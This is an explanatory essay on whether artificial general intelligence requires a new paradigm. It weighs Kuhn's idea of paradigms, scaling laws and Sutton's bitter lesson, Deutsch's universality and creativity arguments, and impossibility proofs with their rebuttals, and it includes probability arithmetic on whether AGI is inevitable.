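# A New Paradigm as the Route to AGI: The Case for a Conceptual Breakthrough and the Sceptical Replies

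## What counts as a new paradigm, and what is claimed for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system with the breadth of human intelligence. Several of the largest AI companies aim to build one, mainly by enlarging and refining the kind of system they already sell. Others think this approach will fall short, including the physicist David Deutsch, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They give different accounts of what is missing, but all three think AGI depends on an idea that today's leading systems do not contain. This claim is usually shortened to "AGI needs a new paradigm". How plausible it sounds depends a good deal on what counts as a paradigm and what counts as AGI, and people on every side use both terms loosely.

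### How developers build a frontier system

A frontier system, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, is built on a neural network, a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights. Almost all of these models arrange their units in a 2017 design called the transformer.

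*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes the current recipe, which begins with pretraining. Developers give the network an enormous body of human-made text, and at each point the network predicts what comes next. An automatic procedure compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over a very large number of predictions, the network learns grammar, facts and programming languages, though nobody has written any of these into it.

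In post-training, which comes next, developers train the network on examples of instructions and good responses so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. A checker scores the attempt, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Genewein and colleagues, over the past year these later stages have started to match and overtake pretraining as the largest use of computation.

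Once a model is in use, developers can still get better results by using more computation for each answer. The model may write out intermediate steps before answering (called chain of thought), or produce several attempts for a search procedure to choose among. It may also look up documents or run other software. None of this changes the model's weights. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes the weights as "frozen in time". A model that works on one company's code for a week ends the week with the same weights, so any information it needs to keep from that work must be in its input text or stored outside the model.

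Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe, as it stands, will not reach human-level AGI. They cite no survey, but they work at one of the companies with most to gain from the recipe. If they are right, nearly everyone thinks something must be added, and the disagreement is about how big the addition has to be.

### Paradigm shifts and evolutions

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave "paradigm" its modern sense in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he used it narrowly for an admired piece of work, such as Newton's *Principia*, that other scientists take as a model for their own, and broadly for the whole set of theories, instruments and values that a scientific community shares. Margaret Masterman complained that he had used the word in many different ways, and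 he added a postscript in 1970 partly to answer her. AI researchers have mostly borrowed the broad sense. They have also extended it beyond Kuhn's subject, since he was writing about the natural sciences, a point made in a guide from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

In Kuhn's account, scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles inside a paradigm and expect to succeed. When a puzzle resists them, they ignore it or explain it away. If enough of these "anomalies" pile up, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm. A revolution then follows if a rival can solve most of the anomalies while keeping most of what the old paradigm could do. Kuhn denied that any rule settles how much a puzzle matters.

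Kuhn's account fits the argument about AGI rather well. Nobody disputes that current systems fail to learn lastingly from experience. Engineers at a large laboratory treat this as a puzzle for one of their teams to solve, while those who expect a new paradigm see it as an anomaly. The field is not yet in crisis, since Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. On Kuhn's account, most researchers would not be looking for a replacement at this stage, whether or not the field needs one. Their staying with the current recipe is therefore weak evidence that it is enough.

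Genewein and colleagues make a more practical distinction. They classify a topic as an evolution of the current paradigm if it already has a very large research community working with frontier-scale models. Examples are near-unlimited context, working memory and continual learning (lasting learning from experience while a system is in use). Paradigm shifts are more dramatic changes, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure, hardware that imitates the spiking of biological neurons, or pretraining by reinforcement learning. They think AGI will require some of these evolutions, and suggest that shifts will probably come when evolution of the current paradigm reaches its limits.

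This line between paradigm shifts and evolution is weak because it depends partly on how many people work on an idea, which has little to do with how much of a change the idea makes. World models, internal models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions, fall on both sides. An "explicit" world model is among the possible shifts, while a "robust internal" one is part of the ongoing evolution. Genewein and colleagues also discuss Mamba and S4 under evolution, although these designs drop attention, the transformer's central mechanism.

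A cleaner test is whether a change alters the basic architecture, the learning method or the theory of intelligence behind them. A change that does is a paradigm shift, and one that adds something but leaves all three intact is an evolution.

The move from symbolic AI to neural networks easily counts as a change of paradigm. In the 1970s, as Transformer recounts, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and transcribed the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Neural networks, which Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in a simple form in the late 1950s, learn from examples instead. Everything on the list changed, including the idea of what expertise is. The move even brought a loss of the kind Kuhn described, because a rule-based program can display the rules behind a diagnosis and a network can display only its weights.

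Deep learning is a less clear case. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network Ilya Sutskever helped build, beat the established methods of image recognition. This overturned the way of working of researchers who had spent years designing visual features by hand, but to anyone already committed to neural networks, it was Rosenblatt's idea with more layers and far more computation. The transformer, five years later, counts as a shift under the test because it was a new architecture, but it still learned by small corrections to its weights.

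Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and write long chains of thought before answering, look like an evolution of earlier models, because developers kept the transformer and added training and computation. But someone who said in 2023 that language models could not do hard mathematics without a new paradigm could cite reasoning models as that paradigm. An opponent could cite the same models as a refutation, because they are language models. By 2026, computation at answer time had become part of the standard description of the current paradigm. A claim that AGI needs a new paradigm is testable only if whoever makes it specifies beforehand what would count as one.

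Continual learning, if researchers achieve it, could be either an evolution of the current paradigm or a shift to a new one. Genewein and colleagues mention that some people already use "continual learning" for systems that save useful outputs and consult them later. That would be an evolution, because it requires no change to the weights. A system that rewrote its own weights every day without losing what it had learned would drop a defining feature of the current approach, which is that weights stay fixed after training. It would be fair to call that a shift, regardless of how many people worked on it.

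Whether an approach counts as a new paradigm depends on how finely one divides the history of AI. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a family tree that runs through neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. The useful question is then which common ancestor AGI will share with today's language models. On Alexander's reading, LeCun would branch off just before the transformer and keep deep learning, while Marcus would combine insights from deep learning with something else. Deutsch would go back further than either. In a talk summarised in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he described AI, considered as a computer program,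 as the opposite of AGI, which suggests that the two share little beyond running on a computer.

The label "new paradigm" can cover very different views. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of published forecasts, counts two groups as "paradigm shift advocates". The first group wants targeted improvements to deep learning and expects AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. The second wants a radical departure and expects AGI in the 2050s or later. Google DeepMind's researchers would classify many of the first group's views as evolution rather than a new paradigm.

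### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

The opposing view to all of these is that progress will come mostly from more computation. Its best-known source is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes a recurring pattern in the history of AI. Researchers build human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while and is satisfying, but progress then stalls, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that uses much more computation. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course some twenty years later, with search and learning from self-play. Statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract in speech recognition, and deep networks replaced hand-designed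 features in computer vision. Sutton attributes this pattern to the steady fall in the cost of computation.

According to the scaling hypothesis, present systems will become AGI within the current paradigm, given enough computation, data and parameters, and broadly the same methods. Its empirical support comes from scaling laws. In the simplest form, a model's prediction error L falls with training computation C as L = aC^(−b), where a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. Each doubling of C multiplies the error by 2^(−b). If b were 0.05, for illustration, each doubling would cut the error by about 3.4 per cent, and halving the error would take twenty doublings, or roughly a million times the computation.

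A millionfold increase in effective computation could take only six years if current trends last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Multiplied together, these give about elevenfold growth a year, which they round down to ten. Hardware and spending contribute a factor of 3.75 and better algorithms a factor of 3, so new ideas, mostly small ones, account for nearly half of the growth even on the path that the scaling side proposes.

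Sarma and colleagues distinguish whether the scaling laws will continue to hold from whether the resulting improvements will amount to general intelligence. The second question is much harder, because lower prediction error is not itself a capability. Genewein and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for some optimism. AIXI, a mathematical ideal due to Marcus Hutter, is an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, updates on what it observes and chooses the actions with the best expected long-run reward. No computer can run it. But prediction could in principle account for most of AIXI's ability, and one can view pretraining on internet-scale data as a limited approximation to its ideal predictor, to which developers then add planning. Genewein and colleagues say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. They also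 acknowledge that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computation for each modest gain, so an argument about what happens in the limit of unlimited computation is of little use for predicting the next ten years.

Sutton's essay supports a weaker claim than the scaling hypothesis. The methods he describes as winning in chess, Go and speech recognition were often new and at odds with what most specialists were doing. The essay counts against new paradigms that build in a theory of how people think, but it leaves room for a new general method of learning or search, and Sutton now criticises the way language models learn. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, and that the gains come from searching more efficiently, so someone still has to find better ways to search.

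### Four claims in one thesis

People who say that AGI needs a breakthrough are usually asserting several things at once:

- The possibility claim: some physically realisable program would be an AGI.
- The necessity claim: the current paradigm and its evolutions will not reach AGI, so a paradigm shift is required.
- The sufficiency claim: the proposed new idea, once found, would be enough.
- The availability claim: someone will find the idea, within a stated time or eventually.

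These claims need separate support. An argument that language models lack some ability bears on whether a new paradigm is necessary, but it doesn't show that supplying that ability would be enough, since a system might lack something else too. Deutsch and the people who expect scaling to work agree that AGI is possible, but the idea has critics. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the interviewer says that the psychologist Steven Pinker has called AGI an incoherent concept, and Pinker replies that intelligence is a "gadget" that solves certain problems in certain environments and maybe not in others. If that is right, it is unclear what the claim that AGI is possible refers to.

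Deutsch accepts the claims of possibility and necessity but rejects near-term availability. He holds that the possibility of AGI follows from the laws of physics. In his essay *Creative blocks* (2012), he argues that programmers cannot specify what distinguishes human brains in the way they specify every other attribute of a program. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he describes an early split between people who thought AGI impossible and people who thought it imminent, and says both were mistaken. According to the Leverhulme Centre's summary, he calls AGI inevitable but very hard and sees no sign that it is near.

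Many people conclude that AGI is far off because it requires a new paradigm, but this follows only if the new paradigm is also far off. Alexander challenges this inference in his post. He grants for the sake of argument that language models will never be AGI, but still thinks the missing paradigm could arrive within a few years.

### Two ideas of AGI

Sarma and colleagues define AGI by performance, as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Their wording is close to that of OpenAI's charter. They concede that this definition leaves unclear which tasks qualify and how many make "most". Genewein and colleagues use a similar performance standard, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

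Deutsch defines it by what a mind does. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he responded to a test for AGI proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that thinking is primarily a matter of choosing motivations, and that science consists of seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, and criticising and testing them. His view draws on Karl Popper's philosophy of science, which the editor's introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) summarises as the view that theories are bold conjectures that people can test against evidence but do not derive from it.

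On this second definition, the claim that AGI requires a new paradigm needs little further argument. If training only extracts patterns from data, and explanations never come from data, then no amount of the present kind of training will produce an AGI. The first premise is the weak point, because a network trained on data might come to make conjectures even though nobody designed it to.

Under RAND's definition, the claim that AGI needs a new paradigm is a forecast, and evidence can count against it year by year. Sarma and colleagues would look at whether models from training runs of $10 billion or more cope with unfamiliar reasoning, causal inference and long multi-step problems, or stay brittle there. The definition also requires a system to do only "most" paid work. Perhaps only a small share of that work requires a new explanation of anything, in which case a system could fail at all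 of that share and still qualify. Scaling could then produce AGI as RAND defines it, even if AGI as Deutsch defines it still required a breakthrough. Objections about memory or planning do bear on RAND's definition, because ordinary jobs need both. Another definition in the RAND review, from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores models against ten areas of human cognition. GPT-5 scores 57 per cent, with long-term memory among its critical deficits. Someone who uses that definition has reason to think something is missing, though an evolution of the current paradigm might supply it.

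Even small differences between performance definitions can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

The two ideas of AGI come closest in research, which is paid work and also produces explanations. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI outputs includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. On RAND's definition, this is straightforward evidence of progress towards AGI. Deutsch could answer that a proof is not yet an explanation, and would want to know who chose the problems and why. He denies that anyone can test for AGI the way one tests software. If he is right, nothing a language model achieves could refute the claim that AGI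 needs a new paradigm, but good results from a system built on a new idea would not, by themselves, show that the idea was sufficient.

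## From possible in principle to inevitable

Deutsch bases his confidence that AGI is possible on physics, not on the performance of any existing system. Many people share that confidence, and some go further and call AGI inevitable, a claim that needs much more support.

### The argument from universality

The argument for possibility is short:

1. The brain is a physical system, and a person's ability to think comes from the physical processes in it.
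2. A universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as anyone likes.
3. A sufficiently accurate simulation of a brain would have the brain's cognitive abilities.
4. So some program has those abilities, and a computer running it would be an AGI.

The premise about simulation is called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a simple idealised machine could carry out any calculation that a person could do by following rules. In 1985 Deutsch extended this to nature, claiming that a single kind of computer can simulate every finite physical system. In his conversation with Walker and Pinker, he argued from his proof that a universal quantum computer can compute whatever any other quantum computer can, adding that an ordinary universal computer can compute the same classical functions.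 He concluded that one machine can perform any computation that a physical object can, so a program that meets the criteria for AGI must exist.

The proof is narrower than this conclusion. It compares computers with one another and extends to brains only if brains obey quantum theory as physicists now formulate it. They probably do, but physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity, and a better theory could include processes that no computer can simulate. The principle is a well-supported hypothesis about the physical world, and the 1985 result shows that quantum theory is compatible with it.

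The proof also sets no limit on the time and memory required. In the abridged version of *Creative blocks* from the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch adds that the computer must have enough of both. To track 300 interacting two-state particles exactly, a conventional computer would in general have to store about 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?*, a blog post on Deutsch's essay, points out that his proof used a broader notion of computation than Turing's. The difference does not change which classical functions a machine can compute, but it may change how long the machine takes.

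The brain fills part of this gap. It runs on roughly 20 watts and fits inside a skull, so human-level thought cannot require an astronomical quantity of energy or matter. Anyone who accepts that brains are physical can infer that matter can think, without any theorem about computers. But this proves only that brain tissue can do the job, and the conclusion extends to silicon only if silicon can do the same work with a practical amount of resources.

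Neither argument shows how to write the program. Pinker made a similar point to Deutsch, remarking that no engineering company is going to reach AGI by building a universal Turing machine. Deutsch agreed and said that such a machine would mainly lack knowledge. The chip in his washing machine is also a universal computer, so it could in principle run any program. But it comes with almost none built in, and someone has to create the knowledge that goes into the rest.

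### Thought beyond computation

The best-known argument that no program could think as people do starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), argued that a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true, so human understanding cannot consist in following those rules. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only if she knows that the rules are consistent. Nobody knows that about the rules their own brain follows, if it follows any, and mathematicians do make mistakes.

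Even if Penrose is right that no program could be an AGI, people might still be able to build one. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) observes in *The Singularity* that Penrose regards the brain as a mechanical system that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. Engineers might then build a device that uses the same processes. If Penrose is right, AGI would require a new paradigm in a much stronger sense than LeCun or Marcus intends, since no change of software would be enough. Deutsch finds it implausible that quantum effects explain what is special about the brain, and reports that most researchers in the quantum theory of computation agree with him.

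Conscious Entities offers a different argument for the same conclusion. To apply a rule, one must first recognise the things it applies to. If recognition itself followed rules, one would have to recognise the things those rules applied to, and so on without end. On this argument, recognition follows no rules, so no program can do it. But the regress stops if the lowest level of the system responds to its input without recognising it, as a light switch responds to a finger. Image classifiers such as AlexNet now use arithmetic on pixel values to recognise thousands of kinds of object on ordinary computers.

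Other critics accept that a brain could be simulated but deny that the simulation would think. A reader's comment below the same post makes the familiar argument that a computer simulating the water cycle does not get wet. That is true of water, but some simulations can produce real results. A simulated calculator adds, and a proof found by a simulated mathematician is a proof. Deutsch and Pinker disagreed on the harder question of whether a simulated brain would also have experiences. Chalmers sets that question aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, and defining AGI by the work it can do also makes it possible to set the question aside.

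The remaining premise is that thinking is entirely physical. Someone could reject it by holding that a non-physical mind affects what the brain does in ways that nobody can emulate. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this strong form. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled, but few people in the dispute over AGI base their arguments on strong dualism.

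### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), accept that the brain is physical but conclude that AGI is impossible. They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer. They call the brain complex because it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts and their interactions change over time, and small differences grow into large ones. As a result, equations that fit the brain's past behaviour may not fit its future behaviour.

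Much of this is right about prediction. No forecaster can say what the weather will be on a particular day next year, but a weather model can generate realistic weather, with fronts and storms that develop much as real ones do. Similarly, an AGI needs to think competently, but it does not have to reproduce the thoughts a particular person would have had.

Landgrebe and Smith can answer that meteorologists have good equations for the atmosphere, while nobody has anything comparable for the brain. That is true at present, but to prove the obstacle permanent they would have to show either that the physics of neurons is not computable or that every route to general intelligence requires a mathematical model of the brain. The second claim looks doubtful, because in the past decade developers built systems that write fluently even though nobody had a mathematical model of how people produce language.

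### A proof about learning from data

A program might exist and still be impossibly hard to find. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most ambitious argument of this kind in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They grant that cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists, but claim to prove that nobody can feasibly obtain it by machine learning.

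They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as necessary from a distribution D of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

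Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s, and n measures how long a description of s must be. If 3 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 3 per cent of the time, and A has to beat that by the margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations grow more complex, though no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Ingenia need not succeed every time, so long as the chance of success is not negligible. These conditions are deliberately easy, because a task that is infeasible under them should be harder under real ones.

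The proof works by contradiction, using another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are almost as different as they can be.

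Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could feed it the bit strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat this a reasonable number of times, and keep the best program. Whether that program beat chance would show whether the labels were predictable. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

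"Intractable" here means that the time and data any method needs grow so fast with n that situations of real-world complexity would require astronomical amounts of both. The formal result is that the problem is NP-hard, so calling it intractable relies on the widely held but unproved conjecture that no fast method exists for problems in that class. From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may look impressive but will be wrong in exponentially many situations.

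The weak point is the distribution D. It starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but when Ingenia's method is applied to Perfect-vs-Chance, it becomes any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, shows that a method might learn well from human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's bit strings, which have nothing to do with people. The proof rules out a method that learns from every efficiently sampleable distribution, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are not feasibly learnable.

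Guerzhoy supports the point with a reductio. The mathematics still works if "situation" becomes "photograph" and "human behaviour" becomes "the correct label". The argument would then imply that no one can feasibly train a network to classify ImageNet, the photograph collection on which AlexNet famously succeeded. It would even imply that a network can't feasibly learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. He suggests the mistake is like calling a particular logic puzzle hard because some puzzles in its class are hard.

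One objection is that human behaviour could be close to arbitrary, because people can follow almost any procedure with pencil and paper, including some whose results look random to anyone who sees only the input and output. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps, and that the task may stop being interesting if they do not. Nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, and an AI does not need to do so to be human-like. It does need to be able to encrypt a message when given the key.

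Guerzhoy also points to inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some kinds of pattern over others. No method does well on every possible problem, but one whose preferences suit its data can learn quickly, as convolutional networks do with images. Guerzhoy allows that people may never find the biases that would suit AGI. He says only that nobody has proved they won't, and he does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible. His objection to the proof looks decisive, because repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which no one has.

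Even a repaired proof would not show that AGI is impossible. Ingenia may use any method but has only examples of human behaviour to work from. An engineer with a detailed brain scan or a correct theory of intelligence would be solving a different problem, as would one who trains a system by reinforcement learning against a checker that rewards any answer that works, whether or not a person would have given it. The target differs too, because a system could do most paid work as well as people do while behaving quite unlike them, as chess programs already do in chess. Deutsch, who thinks that imitating behaviour misses what matters about minds, could accept the theorem and still believe that AGI is possible.

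### From a capacity to an event

Van Rooij and colleagues also make a point about inevitability that holds despite the problem with their proof. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and argue that no one can claim a search is bound to succeed without a feasible procedure that is sure to find the object if it exists. Nobody has such a procedure for AGI, and Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. This demanding standard suits a mathematical guarantee, but most people who call AGI inevitable mean only that enough people will keep looking until someone finds it.

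Chalmers gives a careful version of the looser claim. He concludes that there will be AI of at least human level "before long, absent defeaters", where "before long" means within centuries. One of his arguments is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that emulating it would produce AI. Another is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

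After hearing Chalmers speak, a writer on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) objected to the phrase "absent defeaters", taking it to mean absent anything that might get in the way, which would make the argument nearly empty. Chalmers rules out that reading in the published paper, where a defeater is something that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Prinz (2013) accordingly reads Chalmers as concluding that superintelligence is likely "but not quite inevitable", with the odds depending on how likely the defeaters are.

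Under this definition, failing to find the necessary idea is not a defeater. If nobody ever works out how to build an AGI, people never had the capacity to build one, and the premise that they will have it is false. Chalmers therefore has to assume, or argue separately, that someone will make the discovery a new paradigm requires. He acknowledged in 2010 that nobody had yet made it, calling software the biggest bottleneck and writing that "no-one has come close" to finding the right algorithms.

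Chalmers's two arguments offer ways around the missing idea. Emulation would let people copy a brain without understanding why it works, though they would need far better scans and models of neurons than they have. Artificial evolution would let a blind process find the design, but Chalmers mentions the possible objection that evolution produced intelligence on Earth by luck. Creatures who wonder how intelligence arose always live on a planet where it did, even if it fails to arise on nearly every other one, so a single success on Earth is poor evidence that the process is reliable.

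Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is broader. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development does not cease. Together with the universality argument, this would imply that people will eventually build AGI. But the conjecture is unproven, and it requires only that people keep trying, when the outcome also depends on whether their efforts keep a reasonable chance of succeeding.

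Deutsch's position is less clear. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence reports that he calls AGI inevitable, but it does so in a list of points from his talk, not in a quotation. In conversation with Walker, he said of AGI, "I'm sure it will be one day – I expect it will be", which is confident but weaker than calling it inevitable. In the Oxford Martin School version of his essay, he claims only that AGI must be possible.

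Deutsch does not treat progress as guaranteed either. The principle Pinker credits to him is conditional: given the right knowledge, people can solve any problem that the laws of nature do not make insoluble. In the same conversation, Deutsch said that most past societies kept themselves stable by destroying creativity, and that civilisation is now in serious danger from its enemies. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes enlightenments that began and then ended in Athens and Renaissance Florence. If progress can stop, an invention that depends on it can fail to arrive. The sensible reading of his "inevitable" is "inevitable if progress continues", which puts him close to Bostrom.

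### The arithmetic of "eventually"

If a discovery has some chance of happening every year, whether it must eventually happen depends on how that chance changes over time.

Let h(t) be the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that someone makes the discovery at time t, given that nobody has yet. Over a very short interval dt, the chance of no discovery is 1 − h(t)dt. Multiplying these chances together over all the intervals up to time T gives

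P(no discovery by T) = exp(−H(T)),

where H(T) is the total hazard, the sum (strictly, the integral) of h from now until T. The chance that the discovery never comes is exp(−H), with H the total over all future time. Eventual success is certain only if that total is infinite.

A constant hazard passes this test. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of no discovery is about 8 per cent after 50 years and 0.7 per cent after a century, and it keeps falling towards zero. But suppose the hazard starts at 5 per cent a year and shrinks by 5 per cent a year, perhaps because researchers try the most promising ideas first or because funders lose patience. Then h(t) = 0.05e^(−0.05t), and the total hazard over all time is 0.05/0.05 = 1. The chance that the discovery never happens is therefore e^(−1), or about 37 per cent, even though it remains possible in every year.

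| Hazard at the start | Yearly decline | Total hazard | Chance of never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | none | infinite | 0% |
| 5% a year | 1% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 5% a year | 5% | 1 | 37% |
| 5% a year | 10% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1% a year | 5% | 0.2 | 82% |

A discovery can be inevitable even if its hazard rate falls over time. If the rate starts at 5 per cent a year and declines as 1/(20 + t), with t in years, the cumulative hazard is still infinite, so the discovery is certain to come eventually. It may take a long time, though. The chance that it has not happened is 10 per cent after 180 years and 1 per cent after 1,980.

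Deutsch would object to putting numbers on this. He told Walker that the real probability of such an event is unknowable because it depends on vast numbers of unknown forces. The figures here are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the hazard rate for AGI. But whatever the numbers are, anyone who says AGI is "inevitable" has to believe that the hazard rate adds up to an infinite total over time.

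They have to believe that research will continue, and at a level that keeps the hazard from falling too fast. Bostrom's proviso that effort doesn't cease is too weak, because a handful of people could work on AGI for ever while their yearly chance of success shrank quickly enough to leave a large chance that they never succeed. If neuroscientists keep improving their scans and models for other reasons, such as medicine, their progress towards emulation could keep the hazard above some minimum even after AI researchers have run out of ideas.

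They also have to believe that the idea is within reach of human beings, or of machines that human beings can build. Deutsch argues that it is. Humans have the ability and apes do not, so the information needed for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He infers that the answer cannot be all that difficult, and that perhaps a single idea is missing. But a short answer can be very hard to find. There are 2^1000 possible strings of 1,000 bits, or about 10^301, which is too many to search through without good clues.

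If the idea might be permanently out of reach, the estimated chance of finding it each year should also fall as the search goes on without success. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the idea is out of reach, and otherwise a constant hazard of 5 per cent a year. The chance that it is never found is then 10 per cent, however long people search. An observer who knows only this should put the hazard at 4.5 per cent a year at the start, about 2.1 per cent after 50 years of failure, and 0.3 per cent after a century. The estimate falls, although nothing about the research has changed, because each year of failure makes it more likely that the idea is out of reach.

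Finally, they have to believe that nothing will permanently halt the search. A temporary halt would only delay the discovery, provided that the hazard recovers afterwards, but a catastrophe or a lasting ban could prevent it. If the discovery has a constant hazard h and a permanent halt has a constant hazard k, the chance that the discovery comes first is h/(h + k). That is about 91 per cent if h is 5 per cent a year and k is 0.5 per cent, and 50 per cent if both are 1 per cent. If the risk of a permanent halt fades over time, the discovery is more likely to come first, but not certain to. So even with a steady search, AGI is inevitable only if there is no risk of a permanent halt.

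Even someone who accepts all of this cannot infer when the discovery will happen. If it had a constant 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, with no risk of research halting, its eventual discovery would be certain, but there would be an even chance of it taking more than 690 years.

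## Deutsch's argument that a theory of creativity is missing

The universality argument implies that some program would be an AGI. Deutsch argues that nobody has written it because nobody understands creativity, by which he means the ability to come up with new explanations. The blog post *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024) reproduces a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) in which he calls this an unsolved philosophical problem. He adds that once someone solves it, "programming it will not be difficult".

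He makes the case in that book, in *Creative blocks* (2012), and in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). Put together, it goes like this:

1. People do not derive explanations from data. They guess them and then criticise the guesses.
2. An AGI would have to create new explanations, because that is what makes people general intelligences.
3. Nobody can specify a new explanation in advance, because writing the specification would require already having the explanation.
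4. Training works by specifying in advance what counts as success.
5. So training cannot produce an AGI, and programmers need to learn how guessing and criticising work before they can build one.

Deutsch's doubts about training come from his theory of knowledge, so that theory has to be explained first. Someone could agree with him about how people arrive at explanations and still think that training might work.

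### Popper's rejection of induction

Deutsch takes his theory of knowledge from Karl Popper, who was responding to the problem of induction. Induction means reasoning from observed cases to a general rule, such as concluding that the sun will always rise because it has risen every day so far. In the eighteenth century David Hume pointed out that no number of past sunrises logically guarantees another. Saying that induction has worked well so far doesn't solve the problem, because that argument is itself an induction.

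Popper agreed with Hume and concluded that science does not use induction. On his account, scientists guess a theory that goes well beyond anything they have observed, work out what it rules out, and look for that. One black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white, which even a million white swans could not prove. Observation is still essential, but only for eliminating theories that somebody has already guessed.

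*Book Review*, an online summary of Deutsch's book, recounts one of his examples. A woman born in the twentieth century sees hundreds of dates, all in years beginning with 19. If she extrapolated, she would expect the year after 1999 to begin with 19 too. She doesn't, because she knows how calendars work.

An obvious reply is that she has also seen people count past 99, and a learner with that experience could extrapolate correctly. Deutsch would ask why the learner should extrapolate that rule and not another, since infinitely many rules fit everything she has seen but make different predictions about tomorrow. He is right that the data cannot determine which rule to use. Machine-learning researchers make the same point when they say that every learning method needs an inductive bias. They differ from Deutsch over whether that bias has to be an explanation, and the calendar example does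 not settle that question.

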